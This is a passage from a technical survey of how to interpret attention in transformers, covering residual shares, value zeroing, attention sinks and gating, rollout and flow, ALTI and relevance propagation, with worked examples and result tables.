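| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Also layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judged by attention weights alone, a position's output comes almost entirely from other positions. When the measure also includes the residual connection and normalisation, other positions contribute less than a fifth. That is well below the half assumed by some methods, which give the residual connection and attention equal shares.

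Kobayashi and colleagues trace the low share to several causes. In BERT, the value and output matrices shrink vectors to about 88% of their length on average, and heads put much of their weight on vectors that are already short. The learned factors in layer normalisation shrink attention's contribution further. For masked words, where context matters more, the share rose to between 19% and 30% in the middle and later layers. It was also higher in models with fewer layers, at 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest.

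A low share helps explain why researchers can often replace a head's learned weights with equal ones and see little change in performance. But the share measures only length, and a short vector can still carry the information that decides the answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) also objects that the old hidden state preserved by the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers. If a position took in 18.8% from other positions in each of twelve layers and these shares compounded, only about 8% of its final state would come from its original content.

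The figures are also specific to models like BERT, which normalise after adding the residual. Llama normalises before attention, so the last row of the table may not apply to it.

An exact division among tokens is no longer possible in the feed-forward network, which comes after attention. Suppose one of its units adds the evidence from two tokens and outputs only the amount above 1. If each token supplies 0.8, the output is 0.6, but either token alone would produce 0. The arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the 0.6 belongs to each token, though integrated gradients would assign 0.3 to each.

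Kobayashi's group used that method in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) to add the feed-forward network to their maps. They found that it strengthens certain kinds of word combination, both in models that fill in masked words and in models that write from left to right. The residual connection and normalisation around it then largely cancel this effect, so a map that stops after the feed-forward network can exaggerate the whole layer's effect.

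### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues measure a token's contribution without dividing up the layer. Their method, value zeroing, sets the token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward network, and measures how much the direction of the target position's new hidden state has changed. Repeating this for each token produces a map like an attention heat map.

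Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, so the other tokens do not take over the missing token's share. In the two-token example, zeroing each value vector in turn shifts the head's output by 0.08 and 0.4, the same as the lengths of the contributions. Deleting each token and rescaling the other's weight shifted the output by 1.52 and 0.38, which reverses the ranking. Value zeroing therefore measures what a token added to the output, but not how much its share of the attention reduced the other tokens' contributions.

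The method was tested on sentences in which a known word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" shows which is correct. BERT was right 96% of the time before extra training on the task and 99% afterwards, so it must have been using these cue words somehow.

Raw attention weights identified the cue words less well than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by vector length helped considerably, and value zeroing did best across the layers. Adding the residual connection and normalisation to the length-based method made it worse, probably because the masked position's own contribution then dominates the scores.

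Two further tests used rank correlations. The first checked whether a simple classifier could better tell singular from plural using the hidden states of layers that seemed to use the cue word more. The second compared each method's scores, combined across layers, with how much BERT's confidence dropped when the researchers blanked out each word.

| Method | Classifier test, before / after extra training | Blanking test, before / after extra training |
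|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

BERT has only twelve layers, so the classifier test cannot reliably distinguish 0.65 from 0.52, though both are clearly better than 0.10. Value zeroing came first in the blanking test and was a better guide than the weights to which words BERT needed, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak.

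*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses value zeroing on sentences with several cues to measure how much each cue shapes the hidden state of a target word. But value zeroing, like leave-one-out, can miss tokens that duplicate each other's information.

### Long vectors that later layers ignore

All these measures are taken at the output of a head or a layer, and a large change there may not affect the model's answer. Suppose one token contributes the vector (0.1, 5), another contributes (1, 0), and later layers use only the first entry. The first token's contribution is five times as long as the second's, and it scores 0.96 out of 1 on Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure because it determines most of the output's direction. But the second token supplies 91% of what the later layers use.

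Real vectors can be nearly this lopsided. The feed-forward study traced much of the effect it measured to a few entries with unusually large values. Such entries can dominate a vector's length whether or not later layers rely on them.

Finding out whether a contribution matters requires measuring its effect later in the model. Cho and colleagues gave Llama 3.2-1B two words together, such as a man's name followed by "he", and saved the hidden state at the second word. They then put that state in place of the ordinary one for "he" in a set of questions and measured how much the answers changed. Men's names changed the answers more through "he" than through "she", and nouns for people and animals changed them more through "who" than through "which". These differences show that later layers used at least some of what the first word contributed.

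## Why do models put so much weight on tokens with little content?

BERT's separators often have large attention weights and short value vectors. They are examples of attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of weight regardless of what they mean. In language models that write from left to right, the main sink is usually the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 15 billion parameters gave the first token 46.7% of its attention weight, averaged over heads and layers. In one layer, the first token received 83%.

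*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues discovered the pattern in 2023. They wanted an efficient way to run language models on endless streams of text, so they kept only the keys and values of recent tokens in memory. This worked until the first few tokens were dropped from memory. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, then jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping just the first four tokens in memory brought it back down, although those tokens had almost no meaning.

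### How a sink turns a head down

Suppose an attention head usually copies information about the subject of a sentence to its verb. At a comma there is no such information to copy, but softmax still makes the head's weights sum to 1. Spreading them evenly would add an average of irrelevant value vectors to the comma's hidden state. Training can avoid this by giving one position a value vector close to zero and a key that scores higher than the others whenever they match the query poorly. The head then puts most of its weight on that position and adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

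Call the sink position 0. The head's output at position *i* splits into two parts:

$$\text{output}_i = \alpha_{i0}\,f(x_0) + (1-\alpha_{i0})\sum_{j\neq 0}\beta_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad \beta_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i0}}$$

The β weights sum to 1. They are the weights softmax would have produced without the sink, because leaving out one score doesn't change the ratios between the others. If the sink's vector *f*(x_0) is zero, the output is what the head would have produced without the sink, multiplied by 1 − α_i0. The sink therefore works as a gate on the whole head. The identity is a special case of a lemma in Wang (2026), *Abstention and Noise Filtering*.

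In the example "the cat slept", "cat" had a weight of 0.665 and the head's output at "slept" was (0.755, 0.335). We can put a start-of-text marker in front, with the value vector (0, 0). If the marker's score is 4, it gets a weight of 0.831 and the weight on "cat" falls to 0.112. The output shrinks to (0.128, 0.057), 16.9% of the original. If the marker's score is 0, it gets a weight of 0.083 and the head keeps 92% of its output.

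How far the gate opens depends on the query, through the scores:

$$1-\alpha_{i0} = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{u_i}}$$

Here *u_i* is the sink's score and *Z_i* is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, 11.107 in the example. The expression is the sigmoid function of ln *Z_i* − *u_i*, the same function engineers use when they build a gate on purpose.

The algebra may also explain the collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw. Removing the marker from memory when its weight is 0.831 makes the head's output 5.9 times as long, and the outputs of all other heads that relied on the sink would grow at the same time.

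### Why the first token?

A sink has to be easy for heads to distinguish from other tokens in any text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the first token becomes so in the Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. In early layers this pushes its hidden state towards a direction that one or two feed-forward networks amplify, producing huge values in a few entries. Normalisation before the next attention layer then divides the vector by its length, which leaves the other entries close to zero. Later heads therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word was, and compute nearly the same key from it.

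In seven models, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these huge values when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Deleting the first word of a text therefore differs from dropping it from memory, because after deletion the next word becomes the first token and can serve as the sink.

The huge values can produce a sink, but sinks can also form in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and added an extra normalisation step to the output of each block. The largest values fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of sink frequency fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

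Position isn't the only cause either. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, replaced one token of a text with an end-of-text marker, at the start or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. In an ordinary model, the marker was the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests, depending on its position. Full stops, commas and line breaks also often became sinks.

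### Giving heads another way to output nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to output nothing, then sinks should shrink when the architecture gives them a direct way to do so. Wang tested this in small language models by adding a phantom key to every head. No token occupies this extra position, its value is fixed at zero, and each head learns the key's score. Attention weight on the phantom key therefore adds nothing to the output.

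In an ordinary model with 350 million parameters, the first position received 11% of the weight, and its value vector was 0.36 times as long as those at later positions. In one with 124 million parameters, the figures were 6% and 0.42. Adding the phantom returned the first position's value vector to normal length in both models and cut that position's share of the weight on real tokens to below 1%. The phantom took 53% of all the weight in the larger model and 31% in the smaller one. This is good evidence for the main account, since the first value vector was short only when there was no phantom to take the weight.

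The ratios of 0.36 and 0.42 are not especially close to zero, but they are averages over all heads and layers, including heads that may not use the first position as a sink. A more puzzling result is that the phantom attracted about five times as much weight as the first position had received. Wang's other measurements suggest where the rest had been. In the ordinary 350-million-parameter model, 46% of the weight fell on the quarter of positions with the shortest value vectors. With the phantom, 13% of all the weight did, or about 28% of the weight left for real tokens, which is close to the 25% one would expect if length made no difference. Ordinary heads therefore seem to leave idle weight on many tokens with short vectors, and hiding only the first column of a heat map would remove only some of it. (These measurements come from one of three training runs.)

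The phantom improved predictions only slightly. At 124 million parameters, it lowered the average prediction error from 3.371 to 3.366, so the improvised sink had worked nearly as well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has the same device built in. Wang found that its phantom receives 48% of the attention weight in layers that read only nearby tokens and 34% in layers that read the whole context.

Qiu and colleagues let heads abstain in another way, by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

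$$\text{output}'_i = \text{output}_i \odot \sigma(x_i W)$$

The gate contains one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the output, computed from the hidden state at the receiving position. They trained versions of the 15-billion-parameter model with different gates, each on 400 billion tokens or so of text, and measured how much weight the first token received:

| Gate | Weight on the first token |
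|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One number for each head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to value vectors, computed from the token supplying them | 29.7% |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% |
| Computed from the input, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The pattern fits the idea that a sink is a substitute for a gate. The sink nearly disappeared only when each head could close its own gate in response to the current position, and it hardly changed when the gate could close at most halfway. Sun and colleagues similarly found that gates computed from the current hidden state removed sinks in their models, but gates based only on position or on the word itself did not.

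Changing softmax also reduces sinks, but only if the model trains with the change. Softpick replaces softmax with weights that can be zero and need not sum to 1. When Kim and colleagues swapped it into a trained model, the weight on the main sinks fell by less than 2%, because the first token still had the highest score for most queries in the layers they examined. In a separate pair of models, one trained with softmax and one with Softpick, the Softpick model put 24 times less weight on its main sinks. Models may learn sinks because softmax weights must sum to 1, but after training, the queries and keys themselves produce the high scores for the first token.

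### Does gating remove sinks or only weaken them?

Qiu and colleagues describe their gated models as free of attention sinks. Kim and colleagues conclude that gating largely leaves a sink where it was and reduces its strength. These findings are easier to reconcile than they sound, as the first-token weights from the different studies show:

| Study | Parameters | Remedy | Without remedy | With remedy |
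|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 15 billion | Gate | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | 2.8 billion | Gate | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | 410 million | Gate | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Wang | 350 million | Phantom key | 11.1% | 0.7% |

(Wang's figures are shares of the weight on real tokens.)

Gating cut the first token's weight by a factor of 6 to 13 in all three gated models. Kim and colleagues base their claim about location on which position was the strongest sink in their experiment with the end-of-text marker, not on how much weight it had. With the marker halfway through the text, its weight fell from 19.9% in the ordinary model to 5.5% in the gated one, but it was the strongest sink about as often, in 91% and 89% of tests. Without the marker, gating did affect location. The first token was the strongest sink in 58% of tests on the ordinary model and 17% on the gated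 one.

So "attention-sink-free" is a slight exaggeration. At the end of a 1,000-token text, an even share would be 0.1% per token, so 4.8% is still a lot for one token.

The models' sinks also differed in strength to begin with, probably because the models differ in size and training. Kim and colleagues trained their 410-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens, far fewer than Qiu and colleagues used. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model from 100 to 200 billion tokens, their measure of sinks rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with only about a million parameters. In those models, changing the training objective without changing the architecture removed almost all of the sink.

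### Sinks that broadcast

Some researchers have proposed that the model uses a sink to store information for later, rather than to do nothing. Rizwan and colleagues think both ideas predict the same measurable signature. This is true of the attention weights, but we can distinguish the two ideas by examining the value vectors.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) that both kinds of sink exist. They first trained small networks on two artificial tasks. One task required a head to output nothing for tokens with a certain feature, and the network learned a sink with a value vector near zero. The other required the network to add a transformed copy of one token to every position, and it learned a sink with a value vector as long as those of ordinary tokens. The heat maps had the same vertical stripe in both cases.

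They also proved that a strong sink can bring a head's output close to zero only if the sink's value vector is short. Suppose the sink gets at least 95% of the weight and no value vector is longer than 1, so the other tokens add at most 0.05 to the output's length. If the head's output is no longer than 0.02, the length of the sink's value vector can be at most (0.02 + 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.07.

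Fesser and colleagues then examined large vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. In DINOv2-G, they found two groups of sinks. Many in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same update to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

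Their interventions support this division. Setting a do-nothing sink's value vector to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, while doing the same to a broadcasting sink had a large effect. Replacing a do-nothing sink's value vector with an ordinary token's, or removing the attention to that sink, changed the representation much more than setting the vector to zero did.

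What these sinks broadcast is less clear. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary vector. The broadcast content was therefore largely the same for every image, more like a learned constant than a summary of the picture. But *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, cites work arguing that the sink holds global information that shapes the model's output.

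Fesser and colleagues did not test language models, but Wang's measurements of gpt-oss-20b suggest that something similar may happen in them. Six of the layers that read the whole context still gave the first position 9% to 17% of the weight on real tokens, even though their heads could use the phantom to abstain. The value vectors at that position were 1.1 to 2.9 times the normal length. Wang concludes that these layers read the position as content. That seems likely, though a vector's length alone cannot show what it contains.

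Gating may even encourage broadcasting. In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained with Qiu and colleagues' gate, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A sink that remains in a gated model therefore isn't necessarily a weaker do-nothing sink.

### Reading a heat map that has a sink

A high weight on a sink does not show that the token's meaning was useful to the model. But the sink can't be dismissed as idle until someone has checked its value vector. This check matters more for sinks than for ordinary words, because idle sinks and sinks that affect the head's output look identical in a heat map. The check has to include any gate on the value vectors. In one of Wang's models, the first position received 7% of the weight and its value vector was longer than average, but a gate shrank the vector before the head used it.

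If a sink's vector is close to zero, we can leave out its column and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. This recovers the β weights exactly. In the example, the three words return to their original weights, so the map again shows how the head weighted the tokens with content.

However, rescaling removes the information about how active the head was. The map is the same whether the marker's score was 4 or 0, although the head's output is 5.4 times as long in the second case. A head that puts 99.9% of its weight on the sink would have an equally vivid map after rescaling, drawn from the last 0.1%. (Effective attention removes a zero vector's weight without needing to rescale the others, but it has distortions of its own.)

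The problem gets worse when a heat map averages several heads. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to the sink, 0.018 to "the" and 0.002 to "cat", while another gives 0.20 to the sink, 0.08 to "the" and 0.72 to "cat". Rescaling each head without the sink and then averaging gives "the" and "cat" 0.5 each. Averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.12 and 0.88. The second method is better here because it gives the nearly idle head less weight, though it still ignores differences in length among the other tokens' value vectors.

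Rescaling is wrong for a broadcasting sink because it leaves out a vector that the head added to the hidden state. If the sink has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of normal length, the rescaled map describes only the other 0.4 of the mixture.

In newer architectures, the heat map may not show how active a head is. A common software library for running gpt-oss drops the phantom's column before returning the weights, so each row sums to less than 1. The missing amount is the weight on the phantom, and a plotting program that rescales each row will erase it. With Qiu and colleagues' gate, the weights still sum to 1 and don't show how far the gate was open. The average gate value in their best model was 0.116, so a head can put nearly all its weight on one meaningful word and still pass on only a small fraction of what it fetched. Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 use gates of this kind. A heat map for such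 a model needs to be shown with the gate values, just as a map with a do-nothing sink needs to be shown with the sink's weight.

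## Can weights be traced through all the layers back to the input?

Suppose a transformer reads the two-token text "cat slept". In the second layer, a head at "cat" puts a weight of 0.1 on its own position and 0.9 on the position labelled "slept". But in the first layer, the "slept" position put a weight of 0.2 on "cat", so some of what the second-layer head takes in from that position originally came from "cat". Working out how much of each word reaches a late layer therefore requires following the weights back through every layer below it.

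The token label on a late-layer position still has some meaning, because the residual connection preserves much of the position's original content. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) notes that Brunner and colleagues used a learned linear map to recover the original token from later hidden states with high accuracy. But a hidden state can identify its own token and still contain much information from other tokens.

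Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input, attention rollout and attention flow. They had trained a small six-layer transformer and found that its weights differed clearly between positions only in the first couple of layers. In the later layers the weights were nearly uniform, so a heat map of the last layer showed almost no difference between positions. The weights may have evened out because the hidden states had become so mixed that they all carried similar information.

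### Attention rollout

Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of a word reaches a later position, it multiplies the weights along every path between them and adds up the results. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices does this for all positions at once:

$$\tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

Here *A_l* holds the weights of layer *l*, averaged over its heads and adjusted for the residual connection. This connection preserves each position's old hidden state, so Abnar and Zuidema add 1 to the weight each position gives itself. Each position's weights then sum to 2, so they halve them to bring the sum back to 1. If *W* is the averaged weight matrix and *I* the identity matrix, then *A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*. The method therefore treats half of every new hidden state as carried over from the old one.

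In the example, suppose the first-layer weights are (0.5, 0.5) for "cat" and (0.2, 0.8) for "slept". The adjustment turns them into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.9). It turns the second-layer weights for "cat" from (0.1, 0.9) into (0.55, 0.45). Two paths lead from the second-layer position back to each word:

| Path from "cat" in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Through "cat" to the word "cat" | 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125 | 0.55 |
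| Through "slept" to the word "cat" | 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045 | 0.10 |
| **Total for "cat"** | **0.46** | **0.65** |
| Through "cat" to the word "slept" | 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1375 | 0.25 |
| Through "slept" to the word "slept" | 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 | 0.45 |
| **Total for "slept"** | **0.54** | **0.70** |

The raw second-layer weights favoured "slept" by nine to one. After rollout the two words are almost level.

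### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. It computes the largest amount that could flow from the later position to each input word without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which gives the last column of the table. In larger networks the paths share pipes, so finding the total requires a maximum-flow algorithm rather than adding up the capacities of the paths.

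Dividing the flows of 0.65 and 0.70 by their sum gives 0.48 and 0.52. The flows add up to more than 1 because each word's flow is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available. Flow therefore estimates how much of a word could have arrived, while rollout estimates how much did arrive if the weights are literal proportions. Flow also tends to spread its scores over a group of tokens where rollout would pick out one or two. Flow is slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by up to 16 for flow.

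### How well the two methods did

For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema used a task in which the relevant word is known. The six-layer model read the part of a sentence before the verb, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They computed rank correlations (Spearman's, which also runs from −1 to 1) between the attention scores and these changes, and between the attention scores and gradients. They also compared the scores with gradients in DistilBERT on 100 sentences from film reviews.

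| Task and comparison | Raw weights, first layer | Raw weights, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, erasure | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On verb number, tracing the weights back worked much better than reading the last layer. But the first layer's raw weights did almost as well as rollout, and they need no tracing because the hidden states they apply to have not yet been mixed with one another. On sentiment, none of the scores correlated much with gradients, and the differences between the scores are tiny compared with the variation between sentences (a standard deviation of about 0.2).

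Rollout did poorly in later tests. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, masked the highest-scoring tokens in five sets of reviews and news stories and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. A larger fall suggests that the classifier relied more on the masked tokens. Compared with ranking tokens by raw weights, ranking them by rollout produced a smaller fall on four of the five sets, while ranking them by flow produced a larger one, also on four of the five. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's view that flow is more reliable than rollout, and that rollout's strictness doesn't make it more accurate when so many of its assumptions are rough.

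### What rollout assumes

One of those assumptions is that the heads can safely be averaged. Suppose a first-layer head copies information from "cat" to "slept", and a second-layer head reads the hidden state at "slept", but its value matrix filters out what the first head wrote there. Rollout still treats the path from "cat" through "slept" as carrying information. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity and acknowledge that analyzing them separately would require accounting for how the feed-forward networks mix their contributions.

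The fixed residual share can change how rollout ranks the input words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions supplied less than a fifth of a position's new hidden state in BERT. If attention's share in the "cat slept" example is a fifth instead of a half, the adjusted weights become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.04, 0.96) in the first layer and (0.82, 0.18) in the second. Rollout then gives "cat" 0.75 and "slept" 0.25, which reverses the ranking even though the attention weights are the same.

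Rollout also leaves out value vectors, and over many layers this omission can dominate the result. Suppose every position in a 20-layer language model gives the first token 46.7% of its attention weight, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured in their ungated model. At each layer, rollout moves 23.35% of the score remaining at other positions to the first token. That score stays there because the first token can attend only to itself. After 20 layers the first token has 99.5% of the score, even if its value vectors are close to zero and it has contributed almost nothing.

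Another cause, besides attention sinks, is that in models that write from left to right, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias both of their methods towards early tokens. Suppose each position in a three-token text spreads its weight evenly over itself and everything before it. After 12 layers, rollout gives the first token 94% of the score at the last position, and the last token less than 1%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a general version of this result, in which the context of every token converges exponentially on the first token as layers accumulate.

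A score of 94% would be correct if real models mixed information in these proportions, but Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that deep pretrained models do not collapse onto their first token. They replaced the fixed half with an attention share estimated separately for each layer from the model's own activity. For models with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, they also took the value and output matrices into account. They compared the scores with the influence of each position, as measured by gradients and by blanking tokens out, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the scores and the measured influence was 0.62 for attention weights alone and 0.09 for the adjusted rollout. The usual half-and-half rollout did about as badly as the weights alone.

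That is strong evidence that the fixed share was a large part of the problem. However, Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over whole collections of text. Their method predicts how much influence a position usually has. For example, it predicts that models use the middle of a long text less than its beginning and end. They did not design it to find which word mattered in a particular sentence.

Rollout has a related problem even in models where every position can attend to every other. Each layer replaces a position's scores with an average of several positions' scores, so the rows of the map grow more alike. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, each a token. They computed the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the two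 most different rows of the rollout map. It was 0.17 with 3 layers and 0.0000015 with 20. The deeper models predicted age about as well as the shallow ones, but the rows of their rollout maps were nearly identical.

The shared row still contained some information. It was close to uniform in untrained models and less uniform in trained ones. On average, between half and four-fifths of its top six measurements were also in the top six of a gradient-based method, but the correlation between the two rankings over all 72 measurements was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to describe how attention combines across layers, not to explain the prediction.

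### Measured contributions in place of weights

Ferrando and colleagues kept rollout's multiplication but changed the numbers that go into it. Their method, ALTI, starts from Kobayashi and colleagues' exact division of a layer's attention output among the tokens, which covers the value vectors, the residual connection and normalisation. If *y_i* is the output at position *i* and *T_ij* is token *j*'s part of it, the contribution is

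$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1)}$$

where the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of a vector's absolute entries. A token scores highly if its part lies close to the whole output. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 1). The output's size is 4, and the three parts lie at distances of 1, 2 and 5 from it. The differences are 3, 2 and −1, so the contributions are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Multiplying the tables of contributions across layers then gives each input token a score. No fixed residual share is needed, because a position's old content is included in its own part.

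Ferrando and colleagues removed the tokens each method ranked highest from BERT's input and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability over several cut-offs. On IMDB film reviews, the average fall was 0.308 for ALTI, 0.214 for integrated gradients (the best gradient method they tested) and 0.09 for rollout. ALTI came first on all four datasets. Its way of measuring contributions seems to matter as much as the decision to measure them, since multiplying plain vector lengths across layers gave a fall of only 0.148 on the same reviews.

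ALTI still leaves out the feed-forward networks, and it scores a token at zero if the token's part points away from the output, as the third one did in the example. Like rollout, it stops before the classifier, so the scores are the same whether someone asks why a review counted as positive or why it didn't count as negative. A later version, ALTI-Logit, addresses this last problem by dividing the score of a particular next word among the model's attention and feed-forward layers, then tracing the attention layers' portions back to the input.

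### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradients offer another way to tie the weights to a particular answer. If *y* is the score of that answer, *o_i* is a head's output at position *i*, and the other weights are held fixed, then

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}\cdot \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

The right-hand side is the token's weighted value vector, measured along the direction in which the head's output affects the answer. Multiplying a weight by its gradient therefore accounts for both the value vector and an estimate of what later layers do with it, so a do-nothing sink gets a score near zero. If two tokens contribute (0.1, 5) and (1, 0) and the answer depends only on the first entry, they score 0.1 and 1.

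Chefer, Gur and Wolf built a version of rollout on this idea in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). In each layer, they multiply each attention weight's gradient by a relevance score, obtained by passing the answer's score backwards through the network. They set negative results to zero, average over heads, add the identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiply the layers' matrices together. Heads that do not affect the chosen answer then add little to the map.

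Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that the same group later dropped the relevance scores and used only weights and positive gradients, which improved faithfulness in layers where one sequence attends to another. Achtibat and colleagues object that a method that keeps only positive values cannot show evidence against the answer. If a review says "beautiful but boring", a map for the verdict "negative" should mark "boring", but it cannot show that "beautiful" counted against that verdict. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries both the complete gradient and its absolute size as weights. Using the absolute size is meant to remove the classifier's influence and describe attention alone, but if the aim is to explain an answer, this gives up the main advantage of using gradients.

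### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the model's answer and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, back to the input. It does not need an attention map. If a unit's output of 5 is the sum of 8 and −3, those two inputs receive relevances of 8 and −3, so negative evidence keeps its sign. The total stays the same at each step, so the tokens' relevances should add up to the answer's score.

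Attention is difficult to divide up in this way, because a head multiplies weights by value vectors and both depend on the input. An earlier form of LRP for transformers treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half to the weights and half to the value vectors. It then passes the weights' half back through softmax to the queries and keys with the rule

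$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where *x_i* is a score, *s_i* is the weight that softmax computes from it, and *R′_i* is the relevance that has arrived at that weight. For the scores of 2, 1 and 0 at "slept" in "the cat slept", the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the weight on "cat", the three scores receive 0.67, −0.245 and 0. These add up to 0.425. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a constant term, because softmax produces weights even when every score is 0.

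As a result, AttnLRP can credit a word for its influence on the attention weights. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "tired" may matter mainly because it changes the query at "it" and so moves weight towards "chicken". Rollout and ALTI treat the weights as fixed, so they cannot count that effect.

Researchers still disagree about the rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found that AttnLRP's softmax rule made its scores less faithful in the middle and late layers. It also showed that the half-and-half rule can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP leave out the encoding of word order, so some relevance is lost before it reaches the input.

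### Repairing attention flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht extended attention flow by changing the pipes' capacities. One version uses the positive gradients of the attention weights, and another multiplies each weight by its gradient and keeps the positive part of the product. They also compute one flow for all the tokens instead of a separate flow for each.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that a joint flow may not be unique. In the "cat slept" example, a single flow from the second-layer position can reach a total of 1 in many ways, with "cat" receiving anything from 0.30 to 0.65 and "slept" receiving the rest. The scores would then depend on which solution the software happened to find. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that keeps every flow away from zero and from the pipe's full capacity, and they prove that only one solution remains.

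They also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but the theorem holds whether or not the flows have anything to do with the model's answer. The quantity they divide among the tokens is the sum of the tokens' flows. Each token adds its own flow to that sum regardless of the order in which the tokens are added, so its Shapley value equals its flow.

The experiments are more informative. The table gives the average fall in the classifier's confidence after masking the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better:

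| Method | Film sentences (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Flow, weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

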